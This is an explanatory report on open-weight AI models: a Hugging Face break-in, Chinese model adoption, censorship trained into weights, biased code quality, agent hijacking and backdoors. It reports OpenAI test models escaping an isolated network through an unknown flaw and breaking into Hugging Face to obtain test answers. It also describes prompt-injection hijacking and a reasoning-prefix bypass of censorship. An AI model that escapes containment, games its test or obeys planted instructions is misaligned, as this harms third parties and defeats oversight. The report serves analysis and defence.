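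To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first sent the material to leading AI models through commercial APIs. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own network.

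Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure how well they could hack, and had given them a test called ExploitGym on a network it believed was isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

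In an August letter, five US senators cited the case as a warning about American policy, writing that Hugging Face "had to rely on a Chinese model" because American ones refused (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest available. The company has not named the services that refused or reported trying an American open model such as gpt-oss. It has a commercial interest in open models, but it also said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face used open models in its investigation.

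This is one well-documented case in which open weights gave a defender something that closed services had withheld. The intruders were closed models with reduced safeguards, so open weights did not help the attacker. In most attacks, however, GLM-5.2 would be available to both attackers and defenders.

### Slow repairs, scarce staff and vetted access

AI can help cyber defenders a great deal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a two-year US government contest in which competing systems found and repaired flaws in real open-source software without human help. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed before anyone exploited it. IBM has found that breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organizations that use a lot of AI and automation for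 security, though these organizations probably also have bigger security budgets, which may explain part of the difference. None of this evidence is specific to open weights, and Big Sleep runs on Google's closed models.

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and get every user to install it. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one target that hasn't installed the repair. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new open model lets both sides find the same flaw on the day of its release, that attackers need 2 days to exploit it, and that the repair takes 60 days to reach most users. Those users are exposed for 58 days, even though the defenders had an equally good model. If the defenders had received the model 60 days early, the repair would have reached those users by release day. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI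 may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

Many organizations also lack people who could use a model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe "trailing-edge" organizations with old systems and little money, which face better-equipped attackers but can't adopt AI defenses. Hugging Face, by contrast, employs AI engineers and has its own chips. A reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for "the little guys and gals". Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2, but a clinic with one technician would still need someone to set them up and interpret the results. Most recorded attacks with AI have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, so a clinic would often gain more from fixing those than from running a model.

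As an alternative, closed developers can verify who defenders are and then give them access to models with fewer refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program after the break-in and urged other defenders to apply. Vetted defenders can use stronger models than the best open ones, and attackers don't automatically get them at the same time. If Hugging Face had joined such a program before the break-in, the filters might not have blocked its requests, but it would still have had to send attack data and live credentials to another company.

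Vetted access can also end suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. According to the Office of Senator Schiff, a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. A security team in the middle of an investigation could not have waited that long, but it could have kept using a downloaded model.

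Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need it. They can also apply for vetted access, and a large company or government agency would be sensible to do both. Smaller organizations will mostly get AI defenses through the security companies they already pay. Those companies can choose whichever model suits the job, and open weights give them a fallback when a closed developer refuses a request or loses permission to serve them.

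## Whose models the world builds on

Hugging Face investigated its break-in using Nvidia's version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Nvidia had compressed to run faster, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, received none of Hugging Face's data and had no say in the work. Many people in Washington nevertheless believe that China gains influence whenever others build on its models.

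The argument that open models benefit their country of origin has several steps. People download a free model because it is good and cheap to use. Developers then write software and learn skills that suit it, and governments use it as the base for national models. Eventually the model's country of origin gains sales, influence over technical standards, and goodwill. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

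### How widely people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. It counted downloads and derivatives, which are altered versions that other developers upload, usually after fine-tuning. It also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models hosted by many companies.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models and trained a classifier to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. To study governments, Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analyzed an index of national AI projects that he and two colleagues compiled at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

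| What the source counted | Source | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads of the tracked models, to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 56% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 70% |
| Tokens processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 73% |
| Papers using a single model family, authors at Chinese institutions, 2026 | Dunivin | 37% |
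| Papers using a single model family, authors with no known link to China, 2026 | Dunivin | 9% |
| National models with a known open-weight base, to January 2026 | Chavez | 5 of 23 |

Hugging Face download counts total 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025. But Hugging Face counts every request for a file, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one download, and the counts exclude downloads from other sites.

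China's lead also depends almost entirely on one company. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All other Chinese models together have about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. About three-quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the totals are a poor measure of who uses much larger models like Kimi K3.

Derivatives are better evidence that people are building on a model, because each one takes work to make. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, while the share built on European models fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for home computers. They could not count versions that companies keep private.

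The OpenRouter figure covers only the ten most-used open models each month. MIT Sloan reports that closed models process nearly 80 percent of all tokens on the service. If both figures hold for the same period, Chinese open models process about 15 percent of all tokens there. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch between models.

Dunivin's results are the most useful for judging how far Chinese models have spread beyond China. He focused on papers that used only one family of models, because authors who compare many models will include Qwen whether or not they would choose it for their own work. After adjusting for field and date, he found that 9 percent of these papers by authors with no known link to China used a Chinese open model, and about 18 percent used another open model. Researchers in China therefore account for much of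 Qwen's rise in science. But papers take months to appear, so some of these choices predate the latest Chinese releases.

### National models

A government that wants a model fluent in its own language can fine-tune an open one on local text for a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts about 63 government-backed model projects outside the United States and China as of June 2026, of which 25 disclose the model they started from. Llama is used in 14 of those 25, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT. Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT use Mistral's models at least in part. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

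The index will be slow to show any change in this apparently comfortable American lead because it adds up projects since 2023, when Llama had few rivals. Qwen appeared in only one national project before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION, but gained one more each quarter during 2025. By mid-2026 CNAS found it in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese company 01.AI had helped Kazakhstan build its national model. Chavez estimated that at the 2025 pace Chinese weights could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027. The index also counts every project equally, regardless of how many people use the model.

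The choice of base model matters most in poorer regions. Adapted open models make up nearly 80 percent of national AI activity in Africa and Central Asia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Huawei is already marketing DeepSeek in Africa, as the European think tank CFG notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

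A country can build on Chinese models without aligning itself with China. The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on China's Qwen 2.5, a few months after announcing Stargate UAE, a very large data center project with OpenAI and other American companies.

### Do 80 percent of US start-ups build on Chinese models?

On July 29, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese AI. Cotton (2026) cited a report for the claim that almost 80 percent of American start-ups rely on Chinese models. His footnote leads to *Two Loops*, where Luong attributes the number to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who offered it as a "rough estimate". Luong took it from an August 2025 article in *The Economist*.

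The partner, Martin Casado, was talking only about start-ups that use open models. He later explained that these were some 20 to 30 percent of start-ups, which would put the share of all start-ups using Chinese models at 16 to 24 percent. Casado based the 80 percent figure on his impression of the companies he met rather than on a survey, so it should not be cited as a measurement. He gave it nearly a year before Cotton's letter, and the true share may well have risen since.

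Cotton's examples of particular companies are easier to check. Airbnb runs a customer service chatbot on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has an agent built on Kimi. Cotton worries most about Cursor, because defense contractors use it to write software for the Pentagon. He also writes that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products.

Companies choose open models mainly because they cost less. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that a code review at Uber costs at most $0.30 with an open model and between $0.50 and $2.50 with a closed one. Pinterest has cut costs by more than 90 percent by replacing leading closed models with open ones. These savings come from open models in general, so a good American one could offer them too.

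### From users to sales, standards and goodwill

A free model earns its developer little directly. MIT Sloan estimates that open models are 87 percent cheaper to run than closed ones. If this held across OpenRouter, open models' 20 percent share of tokens would bring in about 3 percent of the spending. On Vercel, a platform for running web applications, DeepSeek recently handled more than a third of the tokens while Anthropic received more than half of the spending, according to AInauten's *Why the rise of open source AI isn’t hurting Anthropic … yet*. Even the small amount users pay for an open model may not go to its developer, because any hosting company can run a published model.

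China might gain in less direct ways. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* suggests that Qwen's users could bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and that publicity helps start-ups attract investors and staff. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists undercutting American laboratories' revenue as a motive in itself. This could work even if Chinese companies earn nothing, because American laboratories need that revenue to pay for their next models.

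The argument also assumes that users stay with a model, but on OpenRouter they often switch. Llama had 37 percent of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. MiMo, which the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27 percent by the following month. People who only send requests to a model can replace it by changing a line or two of code.

Users who have fine-tuned a model are slower to switch, because they would have to repeat the training and testing on the new one. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, long after it had disappeared from OpenRouter's rankings. But an American company can still win new users quickly with a model they want. Lambert and Brand found that six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age.

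The most ambitious part of the argument concerns standards. Luong warns that the United States could lose the ability to set the technical standards and norms for AI, and Cotton wants American models abroad so that "we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Chinese laboratories have influenced engineering practice. DeepSeek, for example, helped popularize very large models made of many "experts", which developers everywhere now build. But developers adopted the method because it worked, and using it gives Beijing no power over them. The American company OpenAI designed one of the field's most important shared formats, its API, without publishing its leading models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both accept requests written for it.

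Hardware might be a stronger route to lasting influence. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open releases give Chinese chipmakers models to optimize for. If the most popular models ran best on Huawei's chips, buyers would have a reason to switch from Nvidia. This has not happened on a large scale outside China. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that doesn't rely on American technology. A country that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips still depends on the US government to allow further shipments.

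Goodwill is harder to measure. Kotasthane and colleagues count prestige among China's motives, and a programmer in Nairobi may plausibly think better of a country that gives her a useful tool. No one knows how much that affects her government's decisions.

### What dependence means after the download

Once a ministry runs its own copy of a model, the developer and its government no longer control that copy. The copy keeps whatever the developer trained into it, including any political slant, but the ministry can't lose access through the kind of order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held that month, reports that other countries reacted mainly to the discovery that Washington had a "kill switch" and were less concerned about the danger the models themselves might pose.

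A downloaded model keeps working but becomes outdated. It has no information about events after its training, and if someone finds a flaw, the developer may not fix it. New chips and software may eventually stop supporting its design. Most importantly, the developer may never release a successor. Suppose a ministry's model is five months behind the best closed models when its supplier stops publishing. A year later the ministry will be 17 months behind, even if the closed developers go no faster than before. That gap hardly matters for translating tax forms, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

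The ministry can switch to another developer's model and still use its collections of local text and its tests. The more countries publish comparable models, the less it therefore depends on any one of them. China has several competing laboratories, so users have alternatives if one changes its policy, but the Chinese government can restrict all the laboratories at once.

Beijing has been moving in that direction. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 urging support for open source and calling for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, but the most advanced would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. Draft controls followed in October.

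Companies can also stop releasing open models for reasons of their own. Chavez reports that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release, and that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach to Qwen. Many national projects have built on Meta's or Alibaba's models.

### Should the United States compete with open models?

In its 2024 report, NTIA argued that making the weights of American models openly available could strengthen cooperation with allies and "deepen new relationships with developing partners". It also listed the promotion of democratic values as a possible benefit, according to Accel AI's *Exploring the NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models*. But NTIA warned that American releases could have "unpredictable consequences", since some states might respond by restricting open models and so fragment the internet further.

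The claim about democratic values is also doubtful because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to change the assumptions that users might absorb when they ask about history or politics. An authoritarian government could do this before offering an American model to its citizens, so democratic values are least likely to survive in the countries where they would make the most difference.

Recent advocates rely more on competition. Brookings argues that people everywhere will adopt the best models they can get, so American open models as good as China's would spread widely. It opposes banning Chinese models, comparing a ban to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026) suggests that the United States, by betting on the most advanced models, could be losing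 ground to cheaper open ones. Hedlin contends that closed models can't win this competition alone, because many customers want to modify a model or keep their data on their own machines. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

The opposing view is that the best closed models are enough. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting that frontier capability will bring "unassailable strategic advantage", while China is betting on adoption. Vercel's spending figures support the American bet so far, because customers pay far more for the strongest models even when cheap ones are available. Whether this lasts depends on the gap between closed and open models. Stanford FSI expects that if closed models pull far ahead, other countries will need American services and Washington will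 have great leverage over them. If open models remain good enough for most purposes, that leverage shrinks. Brookings' video *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* puts Chinese models at about 90 percent of American capabilities for a fraction of the cost, which many buyers would accept.

The two strategies are compatible, and Cotton recommends both. Closed models earn revenue, and Washington can withhold access to them. Open models can reach users who can't afford a closed service or don't trust a foreign company with their data.

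Many governments would rather not depend on either the United States or China. CFG warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. It wants the European Union to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing toward European developers. About 40 percent of the national model projects in the CNAS index now train from scratch, the highest share yet. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still be useful, though. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's national model, and the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

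Full independence is much harder. South Korea's SK Telecom led the training of a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch, which took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Stanford FSI describes proposals for a "third stack", in which middle powers would pool their purchasing around open models and varied hardware. It expects these countries to struggle to agree on common standards. The US government might also see the project as a threat and offer individual members separate deals.

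CNAS concludes that even friendly countries will not accept complete dependence on American AI, and that the United States should help other countries build their own capacity with American technology. Open weights suit that policy better than a closed service because a partner can keep them whatever the United States later decides, though this also gives the United States less leverage over the partner.

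## Political censorship and security flaws inside a model's weights

Several leading Chinese models refuse questions or give stock answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors, even when they run on a user's own hardware. American officials also worry about deliberate security flaws, for which there is much less evidence.

### How speech rules get into the weights

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) explains that the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before opening a service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment. It must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening it out and retraining its model.

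*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test. The company submits 2,000 questions, and its model must either refuse or answer within approved limits for at least 90 percent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions. A model that refused everything political might fail, so developers have a reason to teach approved answers as well as refusals.

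A developer can censor a model by removing forbidden material from its training data, or by training the finished model on examples of refusals and approved answers. Both methods change the weights. The developer can also add filters to its website or app, but a self-hosted copy lacks them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes such filters in DeepSeek's app, where they interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that DeepSeek deleted its own answers. A filter probably removed them after the model had produced them.

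Some evidence suggests that later training matters more than the original text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the pre-chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two versions then matched on other topics too, but differed sharply on subjects sensitive in China. The same procedure produced no such difference in Meta's Llama 2. Alibaba's chat training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects, though the experiment can't establish why Alibaba did this.

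### What remains when DeepSeek's filters are gone

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a downloaded model. It collects about 10,000 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these questions. It gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97 percent of cases and openly refused in 3 percent. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times".

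Naseh and colleagues chose these questions because they were censored, so the collection can't be used to measure how often R1 censors political questions in general. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 of those subjects. DeepSeek's V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of the original 10,000 questions.

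A hosting company can change how a model answers political questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on Chinese politics and history. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon's settings or a change to the model could explain the difference between the two versions of R1. Someone who wants to know what the weights contain has to test the downloaded file, as CAISI does.

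### How much Chinese models censor, and in which languages

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The censorship test had 190 questions, according to iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The fourfold figure is therefore a ratio between fairly small numbers. CAISI's announcement was also openly political, and in it the Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

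Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study is more independent. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for each model where possible. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the five American models refused no more than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

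On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals mostly disappeared, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was a version from before the 2023 rules. This suggests that the rules had an effect, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause. They tested the models through APIs, so filters outside the weights may have caused some of the censorship they measured.

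CEIAS tested whether the censorship extends to other countries' politics. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its English answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, K2.5 began by discussing Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. Questions about food or geography rarely had this effect, except when they concerned Taiwan.

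The table compares results in English and Chinese. The CEIAS figures cover the ten most sensitive topics and count answers in which material about China replaced much of what the user asked for.

| Model | Source | Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | TechRepublic, citing CAISI | Answers repeating misleading party narratives | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Party talking points the model agreed with | 7% | 26% |
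| Kimi K2.5 | CEIAS | Answers displaced by material about China | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | CEIAS | Answers displaced by material about China | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | CEIAS | Answers displaced by material about China | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | CEIAS | Answers displaced by material about China | about 14% | about 14% |

The sources used different questions and scoring, so only comparisons between languages within a row are meaningful. CAISI also expanded its question set between the two evaluations. CEIAS asked each question once, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosts may add their own instructions. A self-hosted copy of K2.5 may therefore behave differently from what CEIAS measured.

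Most of these models censor much more in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that GLM-Z1, an earlier model from the developer of GLM-5, answered all 32 political questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen or Hong Kong in Chinese. The English answers show that the weights contained the information. Chinese speakers outside China, including exiles and people in Taiwan, may therefore get worse answers than English speakers from the same weights.

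The same paper found that Qwen answered every political question in Chinese but used party framing in 94 percent of its answers, which a test that counts only refusals would not detect.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found the model about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was six months older, and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. These results do not fit the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found alignment with the Chinese Communist Party "deepening with every new Chinese model" across languages.

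### Political slant in American models

American models also repeat some Chinese government positions, as CAISI's 2 to 3 percent indicates. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. One likely cause is that developers everywhere train on public text, some of it from Chinese state media. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of how this material gets into a widely used training dataset, but notes that nobody has shown that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

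American models also have slants on domestic politics. David Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests in 2024, and most scored left of center. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the worst bias score of six models, at 0.36, but Claude Opus scored 0.24, almost the same as DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports a 94 percent score for even-handedness on its own test. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* also asked 100 questions about sensitive US topics and found no significant difference between R1 and the mostly Western comparison models. R1 may simply share their slant, so this result doesn't show that it is neutral on American politics.

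The largest difference between China and the United States is who decides whether a chatbot can be offered to the public. Chinese developers need government approval, which depends partly on political content. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models. That puts political pressure on companies that want federal contracts, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model that criticizes the government.

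### Whether the censorship passes to models built on top

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a developer who fine-tunes a censored model may pass on the censorship without noticing. It is less clear whether censorship carries over when a developer trains a different model on a censored model's answers. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that each of the six censored at most 0.3 percent of the 10,000 questions.

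*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found more censorship in the same small models. Its method uses a program that makes a model list subjects it avoids, then checks whether the model refuses them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 refused a range of subjects that involved criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. The two studies may disagree because they define censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock replies, so they would have missed a slanted answer that came with ordinary reasoning.

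Very little training data can transfer censorship to a model. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores stayed about the same. It also began to censor other Chinese political subjects. A company that distills a Chinese model could easily overlook 30 such answers in a large dataset, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal the censorship.

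### How well removal works

The best-known attempt to remove the censorship is R1 1776, a version of R1 made by the American search company Perplexity. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the new model's answers to their 10,000 questions, and in Perplexity's tests it reasoned as well as the original.

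But an uncensored answer can still be wrong. R1 1776, for instance, incorrectly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer 98 percent of the questions by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". When they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare the two models' answers, it rated the original R1's as more factual 58 percent of the time. Another OpenAI model gave similar results. Both evaluations came from AI models, which can make mistakes, so these results are only a reason for caution.

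People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, and this can also undo the repair. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found that the repair worked at full precision. After they compressed the model to eight bits per weight, it again refused questions in line with party censorship. Results for the original model may therefore not apply to a compressed one, so users need to test the exact copy they run.

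*Refusal Steering* (2025) changed a model's internal activity while it ran instead of retraining it. This lowered the political refusal rate of an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 92 percent to 24 percent, while preserving its safety refusals and most of its abilities. The paper counts 24 percent as full removal, which overstates the result.

Open weights thus spread the censorship but also let people investigate and reduce it, which they can't do with a closed Chinese chatbot. But this takes some expertise, and users have to suspect censorship before they try to remove it. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about Tiananmen lose little when a model won't discuss it, so the harm falls mainly on people who are asking in order to learn. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions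 praising Mao.

### Is a model's silence a human rights violation?

Censorship in a model's weights most directly affects the freedom to seek and receive information, which Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The covenant binds only states, so a private company does not breach it by publishing a model that gives no information about Tiananmen. Users in Kenya, for example, can also find that information elsewhere.

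The Chinese government's role differs from the companies' because it orders them to withhold the information. Article 19 of the covenant permits restrictions only if they are set out in law and necessary for a purpose such as national security or protecting other people's rights. A ban on discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would be hard to justify on those grounds. But China never ratified the covenant, so it has not accepted the full obligation. A government that has ratified it could breach it by allowing its citizens to use only a censored model.

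The UN Guiding Principles still apply to the companies. A developer that can't lawfully publish an uncensored model could at least disclose the restrictions, if its government allows that. A foreign company that builds a search tool or a school tutor on the model has more freedom, and it can test for censorship and warn its users.

### Less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on R1's raw weights, without DeepSeek's filters. The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and paired each with 121 descriptions of the customer. It gave R1 every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model judge the code.

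When CrowdStrike's prompts didn't say who or what the code was for, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious flaws, close to the 16 percent Lawfare gives for a Western open model. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompts said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly worse code. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. The equivalent site for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

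CrowdStrike and several later reports describe the effect as an increase of up to 50 percent, but the published figures show an increase of 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. There were only 250 programs for each description, so chance could shift a rate by about 5 points. The 43 percent figure is also the largest of 121 results, and the largest result usually overstates the true effect. The AI judge agreed with a human on 91 percent of 85 sampled programs. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is probably real because several related descriptions moved the results in the same direction.

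CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It says it can't determine the cause, but suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate these groups with something negative, which affected the code it wrote for them. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the work in detail in its reasoning.

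### The claim in Senator Cotton's letter

In his letter of July 2026, Senator Cotton made the broader claim that Chinese models write "more vulnerable code when the user is American". His footnote leads to *What's in America's Code?*, a study by the defense contractor Booz Allen that compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6.

Booz Allen told each model that it was writing code for a US federal agency. One Chinese model's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent, but two others rose by only 20 and 5 percent, and Kimi K2.5 stayed level. Claude's code did not get worse. The 130 percent increase is a reason to examine that model closely, but the results hardly support a general statement about Chinese models and American users. The sample was also small because, after refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over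 many tasks and descriptions.

Booz Allen also asked models to build tools for US agencies, with China as the target in one version and Russia in the other. It states that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russia version. But its own chart shows no model refusing more than 80 percent of the China-related tasks. The models may well have been more reluctant to help with work aimed at China, but Booz Allen overstates how consistently they refused.

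### Agents that obey an attacker

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or document so that an agent reading it for a user will follow the instruction as if it came from the user. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulated office.

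The weakness does not affect all Chinese or open-weight models equally. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2's better results suggest that DeepSeek's weakness came from poor security training and was not deliberate, since a developer that wanted its models to be open to hijacking would not need to leave them open to everyone.

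### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only in response to a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. **Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in a major open-weight model.** Cotton wrote that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese models. Booz Allen reports that the models it tested "did not generate backdoors" in the code they wrote, but its tests can't rule out a backdoor in the weights whose trigger it never tried.

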